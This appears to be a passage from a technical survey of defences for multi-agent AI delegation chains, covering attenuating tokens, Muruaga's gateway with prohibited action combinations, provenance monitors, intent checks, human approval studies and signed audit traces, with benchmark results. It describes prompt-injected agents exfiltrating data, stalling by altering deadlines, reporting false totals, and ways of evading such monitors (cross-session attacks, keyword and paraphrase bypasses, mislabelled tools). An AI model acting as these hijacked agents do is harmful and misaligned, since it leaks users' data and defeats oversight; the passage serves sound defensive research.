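Suppose the reading agent obeys the hidden instructions in the sales file. It requests the customer list, and the enforcement point refuses because the agent's token doesn't cover that path. It tries to send mail, which its token doesn't allow at all. It may also have a copy of the orchestrator's token, because an agent presents the whole chain when it calls a tool. But it can't use that token without the orchestrator's private key.

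The mailing agent can't attach a file or blind-copy an outsider either. Once a token lists conditions on a tool's arguments, Niyikiza's design allows only the listed arguments, and this token lists no attachments and no "bcc" field. But a tool with an empty list of conditions accepts any arguments, so a developer who grants "send_mail" and forgets the conditions has allowed mail to anyone.

The token does not enforce Ana's limit of one message. It restricts what each call may contain but not how many calls the mailing agent makes, so the agent could send Ben hundreds of messages before 10:15. Niyikiza acknowledges this and recommends a separate limit on the rate of calls.

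### One server for every handoff, or tokens that anyone can check

The orchestrator created both sub-agents' tokens by itself. A central server could create them instead. At every handoff, the server would compare the requested scope with the parent's, issue the new token and record who delegated what. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal by K. Sweeney, follows this approach. It also hides the underlying OAuth tokens from agents and lets the server withdraw a permission and everything derived from it in real time.

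Niyikiza objects that the server becomes part of every handoff, so no agent can delegate when it is unavailable. This is a serious problem for agents that make tool calls in rapid succession, sometimes lose their connection, or work for different organisations with no server in common.

With offline tokens, the enforcement point needs only the public key of whoever issued the first token. Asor sets out the check in eight steps, and any failure ends it with a refusal. The enforcement point does the following:

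1. Verify every signature in the chain.
2. Compare each token's "par_hash" with a fresh hash of its parent.
3. Check the depth.
4. Check that each token's authority falls within its parent's.
5. Check the expiry times.
6. Check that the caller has the private key for the last token.
7. Consult a stored list of revoked tokens.
8. Check the requested action against the last token.

Step 4 requires every program to use the same definition of "within". In Asor's proposal, "crm.*" covers "crm.read" and "crm.x.y.z" but not "crmx.read". If a parent token limits a query to 5,000 rows and the child token has no row limit, the check fails, because an omitted limit counts as no limit. In Asor's first version, from August 2026, each type of permission could have its own wildcard rules. The September version replaced these with one exact rule, presumably because two programs that interpret a wildcard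 differently could reach different results when checking the same token.

The two proposals differ on who may sign a derived token. Niyikiza requires the signature to come from the key named in the parent token. Asor's steps require every signature to be valid, but specify the signing key only for the first token. Niyikiza's rule is the better one to implement, because without it someone who had copied a parent token might be able to create a child token from it.

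When Niyikiza announced the proposal on a mailing list for OAuth developers in June 2026, Neil Madden asked why it didn't simply use macaroons. Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the old tag, so a recipient can't recover the broader credential. In Niyikiza's scheme, the parent token stays valid and is sent with the child. Niyikiza replied that this was deliberate, because an orchestrator often needs to create several narrow tokens and keep its own authority. Sender binding is supposed to stop anyone else from using the parent. But an attacker who steals the orchestrator's private key can use the orchestrator's full authority until the token expires or someone revokes it.

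| Credential | Who can narrow it | Who can verify it | Does a stolen copy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server, if its policy requires this | Services that trust the server | Yes, unless the deployment adds sender binding |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Only the target service | Yes, within its caveats |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes, within its restrictions |
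| Niyikiza's and Asor's tokens | Any holder, up to the maximum depth | Anyone with the issuer's public key | No, unless the thief also has the private key |

Asor regards central and offline issuing as "halves of one design". A server that takes part in every handoff already has a record of what each parent token allowed, so the hashes and nested checks add little. Without such a server, an enforcement point needs them to reconstruct that record. For Ana's task, which stays inside one company, a central server is probably simpler. Offline tokens make more sense when the next agent belongs to somebody else, but revoking them is slower, since an enforcement point may accept a withdrawn token until its next update.

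Neither proposal is a standard yet. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. The IETF's page for Niyikiza's draft lists it as an individual submission with no formal standing. Its latest version dates from 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Asor's September version, also an individual submission, expires on 7 March 2027, and Asor intends it to converge with Niyikiza's. Each author works for a company associated with an implementation, Niyikiza for Tenuo and Asor for Attenu. Niyikiza describes the rules for comparing a child's permissions with its parent's as the novel part of the design, and formal verification of those rules is still in progress.

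### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and token formats with their eight requirements and found that none met them all. They then built a small version of the central design, a broker of about 160 lines of Python that combines several of the nine, and attacked it. At each handoff, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving program's workload identity (a cryptographic identity issued to a running program). It also checks every tool call.

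A simulation of 2,000 random delegation scenarios tested how much a compromised sub-agent could reach. The environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool and a resource. When agents passed along one broad bearer token, the compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average.

Both numbers largely reflect how the simulation was built. The 8,100 is the size of the environment, and 1.5 is the average number of actions that the scenarios delegated to the sub-agent. If Dantuluri and Sundi had simulated twice as many resources, the improvement would have looked twice as large. They put less weight on the size of the reduction than on the fact that reach depends on the size of the task and stays the same as a company adds tools and files. The experiment confirms that their code has this property, but it can't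 show how closely anyone could fit permissions to a real task, because the simulated tasks came with their exact permissions already specified.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Any correct use of HMAC should give that result, so the test mainly rules out coding mistakes. Eleven targeted attacks, which are more informative, also failed. They included removing a restriction, requesting a wider scope during a handoff, delegating a token that belonged to another agent, and using a token derived from a revoked one. In another test, Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's workload identity, and the stolen token worked. They don't count this as a flaw because they had assumed that these identities were secure, but it shows that sender binding is only as reliable as the system that identifies each program.

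Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop and issuing a new token took about 5.4, while a call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Tallam also measured decisions in single-digit microseconds, using a separate implementation. A broker on another machine would add a network trip, but the checking takes almost no time. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that the main burden is running the broker and the identity system.

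They report that the broker blocked all four of their threats, but this result can apply only to misuse outside the narrowed grant, because a broker that checks only authority can't block a confused deputy whose action falls inside it. They haven't connected the broker to an agent framework or tested it with a live model. A production version would have to correctly identify the tool and resource in each real tool call, which can be difficult. For example, the path "/sales/../customers.xlsx" starts with "/sales/" but leads to a file outside that folder, and a rule that checks only how the path begins would allow it.

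### Harm within the scope, and the trouble with choosing one

Even if permissions were enforced perfectly, a false total in the summary could still reach Ben. Niyikiza lists harmful use of authorised calls among the threats that the tokens don't address. A hijacked orchestrator can also use narrowing as an attack. If it had access to two quarterly files, it could give the reading agent access to only the outdated one, and the summary would be wrong even though the token passed every check. Narrowing also doesn't resolve Muruaga's concern that permitted actions can be harmful in combination.

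The other half of the objection is that real services often make it hard to choose the scope in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a classic GitHub access token with the "repo" scope. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. An enforcement point in front of the service can apply finer limits, but someone has to write those limits.

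*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. A task may have more than one minimal set of permissions, however, and the principle doesn't determine which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found competing minimal grants that allowed different operations for 3.2% of tasks on Google and 29.8–33.3% on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services. Microsoft's own scale of permission levels doesn't help much in choosing between grants, since it can put one that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses that a program can call) on the same level as one that reaches 355.

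The permissions an agent needs also depend on the task, and they can change partway through. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed set of permissions can leave out access that a task needs while including sensitive access that it doesn't.

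One response is to give the agent narrow permissions at first and let it ask a person for more. That works only if the person considers each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve prompts without reading them. But it suggests that a malicious request would reach users who are in the habit of approving requests.

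Software could instead derive the scope from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that does this, but warn that natural language is ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. If software fixes the scope from Ana's words before any agent opens the sales file, the hidden lines can't influence it. In an open-ended research task, however, agents discover what they need by reading, so a request for wider access may be based on text an attacker wrote.

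Surapani and colleagues therefore want evaluations to count blocked attacks, wrongly refused actions and the burden on users. Dantuluri and Sundi measured blocked attacks and speed, but their simulation had no real tasks, so it couldn't test whether a scope was too narrow. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how agents use information about who may do what, supports enforcement outside the model for every refusal that a program can check. It also found that models fail on authorised requests and concludes that training has to reduce those failures.

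## The case for checking each action against history and purpose

Some leaks use only calls that a narrow token would allow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and may send only the totals to an outside auditor. Following hidden instructions in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed the mail tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

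In a delegation chain, two agents can split such a leak. Suppose Ana's reading agent is allowed to open a confidential file and her mailing agent is allowed to write to customers. Together they can send the file outside the company while each stays within the permissions of its own token, because neither token records what the other agent has done. Muruaga therefore wants each call judged against the session's history and the declared task.

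There is some experimental support for including the history. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave a calendar agent a task in which every disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. The last result is unsurprising, since the guard counted exactly what the test measured. The failure of the purpose check is more informative. (A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so how often this happens depends on the model.)

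### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga's design, published in August 2026, is called the Agentic Principal Chain. Its enforcement point is a gateway, shared by all the agents, that holds a signed record of the session's authority. Each principal's scope S has four parts:

- R, the resources it may use
- A, the types of action it may take, such as "read" or "send_external"
- D, the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential
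- X, the combinations of action types that may not occur in one session

At a handoff, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope that the company has set for the receiving agent's role:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

The resulting scope keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain, but every prohibition that either contains. The first three parts do the same job as attenuating tokens. The fourth is new and applies to the whole session. If X contains the pair ("read", "send_external"), the gateway refuses external mail from the mailing agent too once the reading agent has opened the sales file. Ben is a colleague, so the message to him counts as internal and goes through.

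The gateway makes six checks on every proposed action:

1. **Identity.** The caller must be a verified principal in this chain.
2. **Scope, history and budgets.** The action must fall within R, A and D, must not complete a prohibited combination, and must fit the remaining budgets.
3. **Context.** The request must belong to this task and policy version, so that nobody can replay it in another session.
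4. **Approval.** An action with a high impact score needs a token showing that someone approved it.
5. **Evidence.** The gateway must be able to record the action in a tamper-evident log before the action runs.
6. **Intent.** The action must fit the specification of the task.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses the call. When nobody has supplied a task specification, it applies only the first five.

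The intent check uses a specification declared in advance by whoever starts the session, so no model has to infer what Ana meant. The specification lists the permitted resources and action types, along with any resources that are off limits whatever the other rules allow. Ana's specification could permit reading one file and sending internal mail. A company that is unsure of its specifications can have the gateway log violations at first and refuse them later.

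The gateway scores an action by how irreversible it is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval token, which contains a hash of the action type, the resource and the exact parameters. If someone approves a message to Ben and a hijacked agent then changes the recipient, the hash no longer matches and the gateway blocks the message.

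All six checks together took less than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls on an otherwise idle laptop, not counting any network trip.

### Budgets that pass down the chain

A session also has six budgets, which limit the number of handoffs, the cumulative reach of its actions, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. For the reach budget, the company gives each resource a weight from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the weight depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage would be to reverse, and 20% on sensitivity. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry has a weight of 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72.

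An agent can touch a resource only if the resource is in its scope and weighs no more than the agent has left to spend:

```
reach(i) = R(i) ∩ { r : weight(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − spent(i) }
```

Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.2. It has 0.6 left, so it can open a folder that weighs 0.5. It then delegates to a reading agent with a ceiling of 0.5. The reading agent inherits the 0.2 already used and has only 0.3 left, so it can't open the folder even if the folder is within its scope. If its count started at zero, it would have the full 0.5 and could open the folder. An orchestrator that had reached its own ceiling could then get around the limit by creating new agents.

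Muruaga's first theorem is that reach cannot grow along the chain. The proof compares an agent with its parent, the agent that delegated to it. R(i−1) is one of the sets intersected to form R(i), so R(i) contains nothing outside R(i−1). The ceiling never rises and the amount spent never falls, so the agent's remaining budget is no larger than its parent's. Anything that fits within the agent's remaining budget therefore also fits within its parent's. Hence reach(i) ⊆ reach(i−1), and the same argument applies at every later handoff.

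Like the subset rule for tokens, the theorem allows reach to stay the same. It also covers only a single line of principals. If an orchestrator has two sub-agents that keep separate counts, both start from 0.2 and each can add another 0.3, so together they can add 0.6. The proof doesn't limit that total, so a gateway that manages branching chains would need one count shared across branches.

### Why a listed combination cannot occur

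The second theorem concerns X. Assume that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, and that X lists such a pair for each outcome. Then no series of permitted actions can produce any of these outcomes. The series would have to include both members of a listed pair, but when the second one reached the gateway, the first would already be in the session's history, so the gateway would refuse the second.

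The same reasoning applies to longer, ordered sequences. An agent might read a confidential file, copy it into a new file and send the copy to another department without using a prohibited pair. To prevent this, the company can prohibit the sequence read, write, send_internal.

The theorem requires the gateway to decide on one call at a time. Otherwise two agents could each get half of a prohibited pair approved before either half appeared in the history. X must also stay fixed during the session. The hardest condition to meet is that X must be complete. The proof guarantees that the gateway will enforce the list, but not that the list is right.

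The pairs can also block harmless actions, because they prohibit two types of action in either order and the gateway doesn't check whether the message contains anything from the file. An agent that writes to a customer in the morning couldn't open a confidential file that afternoon in the same session. Muruaga's remedy is to let the declared task lift the prohibition on a pair if it explicitly authorises both actions. But if Ben worked for an outside firm, Ana's task would require both actions in the pair whose prohibition protects her customer list. With that prohibition lifted, the list would be protected only by the other checks and by any prohibited longer sequences, which a declared task can't lift.

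### Tests that assume the model has already been hijacked

Muruaga wanted to test the gateway separately from the model's own resistance to attack. InjecAgent, a public benchmark, supplies the session up to the point of attack, so the test only had to determine whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's next call. Without a gateway, the success rate was therefore 100% by construction. In AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel and Slack tools, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call right after the agent's first legitimate one, which produced 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

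| Test and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one prohibited pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

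(Some of the AgentDojo attacks failed even without a gateway, because the inserted call needed something that the agent hadn't yet fetched.)

The second row shows that removing a single pair from the list allowed about two fifths of the thefts, so the guarantee depends heavily on the list being complete. Direct harm remained common because many of these attacks need only one call, and if that call is within the agent's scope, the gateway has no combination to catch.

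The gateway can also miss attacks when tools are mislabelled. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but let through 60 of 200 stealthy ones. Those 60 used two tools for sending data out, one of them named DataExfiltrationTool. The test's classifier had labelled both tools "write" instead of "send_external". With the correct label, an existing pair would have blocked them.

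In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the gateway. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's task. Most of these created a calendar event during a task that already involved writing something. The other four deleted files, and they got through because the list didn't include the pair ("read", "delete").

These are good results for a defence that assumes the model is already compromised, but they are probably close to the best case. Muruaga wrote a separate set of labels and prohibitions for each benchmark, and corrected unworkable policies before the final runs. Each list had only three to nine pairs, so writing one isn't much work. Knowing that nothing is missing is harder, because a company has no benchmark of future attacks to check its list against. The simulated attack was also a single call inserted at a fixed point. An attacker who controls an agent for a whole session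 could mix legitimate and malicious calls or learn from refusals, and Muruaga acknowledges that the test doesn't simulate this.

The gateway also stopped agents from doing some legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Banking tasks were affected most, with completion falling from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting.

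### Rules written from the user's request

Few users would want to write a task specification for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it instead. Before any agent reads outside content, the model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments. For Ana, one rule would allow "send_mail" only when the recipient is Ben. Ordinary software then checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows.

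The model can also propose new rules after a tool returns a result, which may contain an attacker's text. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow. If so, the new rules take effect automatically. If they would allow even one new call, they need approval. An attacker who fools the model therefore can't add an outside address without approval.

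Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using ordinary injected text. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver was set to accept every expansion. The initial rules alone cut it to 2.5%, and it reached zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take a person little time. In a team with a coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. But the whole team shared one set of rules, so this test provides little evidence about narrowing permissions from one agent to the next.

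The solver can verify that an update narrows the rules, but not that it narrows them correctly. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the rules let an agent message anyone on Slack until a tool returns the user's Slack name, and then allow only that name. If an attacker controlled the tool's result, the update could restrict the agent to messaging the attacker, and the solver would still accept it as a narrowing. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the rules state in advance which field of which tool's output may supply a sensitive argument. This helps as long as the attacker can't change that field.

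Muruaga used AgentDojo to compare the Agentic Principal Chain with an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver. Both systems ran on the same model, and Progent's rules were handwritten. No attack succeeded against either. Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, against 58.8% and 86.7% for the Agentic Principal Chain. Progent's weighted average was 1.6 points higher, within the two-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for calling the systems equivalent.

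Progent's rules cover the arguments of each call and don't list prohibited combinations of calls. The tie is therefore no evidence that checking combinations helps on AgentDojo, at least when someone has written good rules about arguments. A fairer test of Muruaga's idea would use attacks in which each call has acceptable arguments but the sequence does damage.

### Tracking where the contents came from

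The example of the auditor's invoices is an attack of that kind, and it would probably defeat the Agentic Principal Chain too. The legitimate task is to read the invoices, write a summary and send it outside. The attack uses the same action types in the same order, and only the contents of the file differ.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each file was made from. When an agent writes a new file, the monitor records that it may contain anything the agent used as input. Before the file leaves, the monitor checks this history against the user's restriction. It detected 89.2% of 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one of the agents tested.

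*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) lets a company state such conditions as rules. One rule can require the body of a message to come from a particular tool that removes private fields. The monitor blocks the message if the agent wrote the body another way, even if the text is identical. Agenra can also enforce Ana's limit of one message, which tokens could not. The monitor deducts the message from a quota before the mail tool runs and doesn't restore the quota if sending fails, so an agent can't use a retry to send a second copy.

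Quotas can be hard to maintain because loosening one permission can block a legitimate task and allow a harmful one. Suppose an agent has one single-use permission to delete file B and another to delete file A, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, although it can now delete A a second time. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and they can prove that certain policy changes won't break existing tasks. Like Muruaga's list, the monitor can still enforce only the rules that someone has written.

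### Asking a model whether a subtask fits the request

Rules about files and recipients don't cover the instructions that one agent gives another. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, adds a check on the meaning of those instructions. The system enforces six other properties with fixed rules, including narrower authority at each handoff and a list of permitted calls. The check on meaning is the only probabilistic one, and it has three layers:

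1. A filter rejects subtasks that contain suspicious terms such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the subtask contains an ordinary word such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious terms, the system lets it through.

As supplied, the model in the second layer caught only 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After Patil trained it on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3% and wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless subtasks in cross-validation, in which each example is tested on a model that didn't train on it. The third layer removed those false alarms in Patil's tests, but attackers could exploit it by putting "verify" in a malicious subtask. When Patil tested the intent check against careful paraphrases, it caught 13% of them.

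More training can't fix every error, because some instructions are ambiguous. One of Patil's examples is "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations". The same words could describe an agent arranging community support or one preparing to sell the data to insurers. Patil constructed eight such cases, and the keyword filter caught none. To tell the two meanings apart, a checker would need information beyond the subtask's text, such as who the partner organisations are.

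The complete system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios. But the lists of permitted calls and permitted output types achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and constructed the attacks so that at least one layer could catch each of them, as the paper acknowledges. The intent check may still be useful as an early filter, because it can refuse a handoff before the next agent receives any authority.

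### Leaving the decision to a person

Muruaga's approval tokens ensure that the action that runs is the one someone approved, but they don't help that person decide whether to approve it. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

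| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% |
| The arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement linking earlier steps to this action | 24.2% |

Showing people more of the history seems to help a good deal. The linking statement may help further, but its estimated benefit of 7.9 points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best interface, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid and judging staged tasks, so employees might take more care with their own company's data. But the volunteers knew that reviewing requests was their whole job, and they spent a median of 33 seconds on each decision with that interface. An employee interrupted during other work may well spend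 less.

Muruaga's test used simulated approvals, so the 8.6-point loss in completed tasks assumes a reviewer who is always available. The burden on human reviewers would be in addition to that loss.

### Beyond one session, one gateway and one run

An attacker can also evade a history check by waiting for a new session. Muruaga devised 24 attacks that assumed the attacker knew the whole design, and the gateway blocked 23. The remaining attack read a confidential file in one session and sent it in the next, after the gateway had started a new history.

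Saved files can carry an attack from one session to a later one. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded between 46.7% and 77.4% of the time across seven models. A defence that reminded agents where a saved file came from and reviewed their actions before they ran cut the overall rate from 69.5% to 10.9%, and agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that spread an injection over more than 50 sessions, with a harmless-looking fragment in each.

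A company could keep the history for longer, but prohibited pairs would then block more and more legitimate actions. If the gateway kept its history forever, an agent that had once written to a customer could never again open a confidential file. Tracking the origin of each file scales better because it restricts only the files that contain sensitive material.

Every call also has to pass through the gateway. That is feasible inside Ana's company, but if her orchestrator passes work to another firm's agent, that agent's calls go through the other firm's systems, and neither gateway has the full history. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off within a single system. Placing the enforcement point closer to the data than to the model makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task, often only who holds the credential.

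Even a gateway that sees everything in a session can miss one kind of misuse. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. When the user has an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers a slot at 10. When the same block is a confidential job interview, it offers 11, although the user's free times are identical. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference between them leaks the reason, because someone who knows the pattern can infer it from the time offered.

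Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that checks runs one at a time can catch this without false alarms. The assistant breaks a rule about pairs of runs. If two runs have the same authorised information, their disclosures must also be the same. A single run can't differ from itself, so every run complies when considered alone, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run can never flag any run. This holds however intelligent the monitor is. When nine language models judged such cases one action at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless cases. When they saw both runs together, eight of the nine recognised the violation every time.

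It isn't clear how often agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues looked for such leaks in 80 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none. A company that wants to catch them has to accept false alarms or compare runs, either as they happen or in a later audit. It can also prevent them by giving the agent that proposes times only the list of free slots.

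## The case for signed records and later audit

If Ana's orchestrator gives the sales file to a reading agent at another company, neither company's gateway can monitor the whole session. Even within one company, neither a narrow token nor a list of prohibited combinations would stop the reading agent from returning a false total.

Permissions can't show whether an agent did its work faithfully, so Laws and colleagues want someone outside the chain to have a record of every step, one that no agent could have changed without detection. Few organisations seem to have such a record. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

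The approach is older than language models. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) introduced it for networks of computers with different owners. Each computer kept a signed, hash-chained log of the messages it sent and received. Other computers replayed the log on a correct copy of the software, and any difference in the output proved a fault. Honest owners could use their logs to rebut false accusations.

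Replay works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually don't, so an auditor of agents can verify who sent which message but has to judge the content some other way. Haeberlen and colleagues also concede that accountability isn't enough when a fault does serious, irreversible harm, such as a cash machine paying out money, and an audit can't reverse the sending of Ana's email either.

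### A record that travels with the task

In November 2026, Laws and colleagues proposed the Verified Execution Trace, a protocol for chains in which each agent does part of the work and chooses the next agent. Ana lists the agents that may take part, sets a deadline and signs both together with her request. After that, every agent that passes on the task writes a message with ten fields and signs it. If the reading agent sends its summary directly to the mailing agent, the message might look like this:

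```
m2 = {
  task:       "ana-0417"
  time:       10:06
  step:       2
  deadline:   10:30
  sender:     reading agent
  receiver:   mailing agent
  result:     "Third-quarter sales rose 6% to 4.2 million."
  remaining:  "Email this summary to Ben."
  allowed:    orchestrator, reading agent, mailing agent
  previous:   H(m1)
}

signature2 = Sign(reading agent's private key, H(m2))
```

H is a hash function, and m1 is the message that the reading agent received. The signature commits the reading agent to every field. By itself, though, it wouldn't show which request the agent was answering, so the message also includes the hash of m1. The reading agent adds m2 and its signature to all the earlier messages and sends everything to the mailing agent. The record therefore needs no central log. The complete trace for Ana's task has her request and three steps by agents:

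| Message | From and to | Result of this step | Remaining work | Previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | Ana to orchestrator | None | Summarise the sales file and email the summary to Ben | None |
| m1 | Orchestrator to reading agent | None | Summarise q3-sales.xlsx, then have the summary emailed to Ben | H(m0) |
| m2 | Reading agent to mailing agent | The summary | Email this summary to Ben | H(m1) |
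| m3 | Mailing agent to Ana | "Sent to Ben at 10:08" | None | H(m2) |

(If an orchestrator gives out several parts of a task at once, each message can list the hashes of all the messages it builds on. Laws and colleagues describe this version, but their experiments used a single line of agents.)

Before the mailing agent starts work, its software makes five checks:

1. The reading agent's signature on m2 must be valid. The software can also verify every earlier signature and hash.
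2. The message must name the right sender and receiver, and both must be on Ana's list.
3. Ana's signature on m0 must be valid, and the task number, deadline and list in m2 must match hers.
4. The deadline must not have passed, the timestamp must be plausible, and the step number must match the message's place in the trace.
5. The mailing agent must not have accepted this step of this task before.

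If a check fails, the mailing agent rejects the message, so the protocol can stop some tampering before it spreads. Laws and colleagues recommend verifying the whole trace at every handoff, because the extra time was negligible in tasks that took about 45 seconds.

The auditor examines the complete trace, usually after the task has finished. It verifies the signatures and hashes, and confirms that every message carries Ana's original task number, deadline and list. It also checks that the receiver of each message is the sender of the next, that no step number is missing, that the timestamps are in order, and that the last message delivers a result to Ana. If these checks pass, a language model then reads the content and looks for misconduct that they can't detect.

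### An altered deadline

The auditor identifies a blame set, the smallest group of agents to which the evidence narrows responsibility. Its size depends on what the compromised agent did.

Suppose the reading agent tries to stall by changing the deadline in m2 from 10:30 to 12:30 and signing the message. The mailing agent rejects m2 because Ana signed a deadline of 10:30, and it can give the message to the auditor as evidence. The auditor would then have valid signatures on two different deadlines. Only the reading agent could have signed the 12:30 deadline, so the blame set contains the reading agent alone.

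Now suppose it leaves m2 alone and alters the deadline in its copy of Ana's message. Ana's signature no longer matches m0, and the mailing agent rejects the trace again. This time, the auditor can't tell who made the change, so the blame set contains both agents. The reading agent may have altered m0 before sending it, or the mailing agent may have received an unaltered copy and changed it to make the reading agent look guilty.

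When a task misses its deadline, the auditor is also left with two suspects. The auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen, then blames the last sender and the intended recipient. If the longest trace ends with m2, the reading agent may never have sent it, or the mailing agent may have received it and done nothing. The proof that one of them is malicious assumes that honest agents always respond in time. If the mailing agent's computer crashed, the auditor would still blame the pair.

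If the reading agent reports a false sales total, every signature, hash and deadline is still correct. The language model reads the trace and names one agent as responsible, but no cryptographic proof supports this choice.

Even a correct blame set identifies only the agent that misbehaved. If hidden text in the sales file hijacked the reading agent, the agent's signature is genuine and the auditor will name that agent. Finding out who planted the text takes a separate investigation.

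### Why a broken link leaves two suspects

Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the two agents on a broken link is malicious, assuming that messages between honest agents arrive unchanged. If both agents were honest, the sender would have sent a correctly signed message and a sound trace, so the receiver's checks would have passed and it would have had no reason to complain.

The proof can't show whether the sender or the receiver is at fault, because a guilty sender and a lying receiver leave the same evidence. To tell them apart, a trusted third party would have to observe every exchange. Laws and colleagues suggest counting each agent's broken links over many tasks instead. If the reading agent has broken links with five different partners, each of which has a clean record with everyone else, the reading agent is probably at fault. This method doesn't help after a single incident,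 or if the agents rarely work together.

PeerReview handles some of these disputes with witnesses, a small group of other computers assigned to each computer. A receiver has to return a signed acknowledgement of every message. If none arrives, the sender gives the message to the receiver's witnesses, which check it and deliver it. The receiver then stays under suspicion until it acknowledges the message, as an honest receiver can. In Ana's case, a witness could deliver an undamaged copy of the trace to the mailing agent, which could then no longer cite a damaged copy as a reason to refuse the task. But this wouldn't show who had damaged the first copy.

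PeerReview adds network traffic. If it has to catch every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to systems of hundreds. It scales much better if its users accept a small chance of missing a fault. Few delegation chains come close to that size, so finding somebody to run the witnesses may be harder than handling the traffic.

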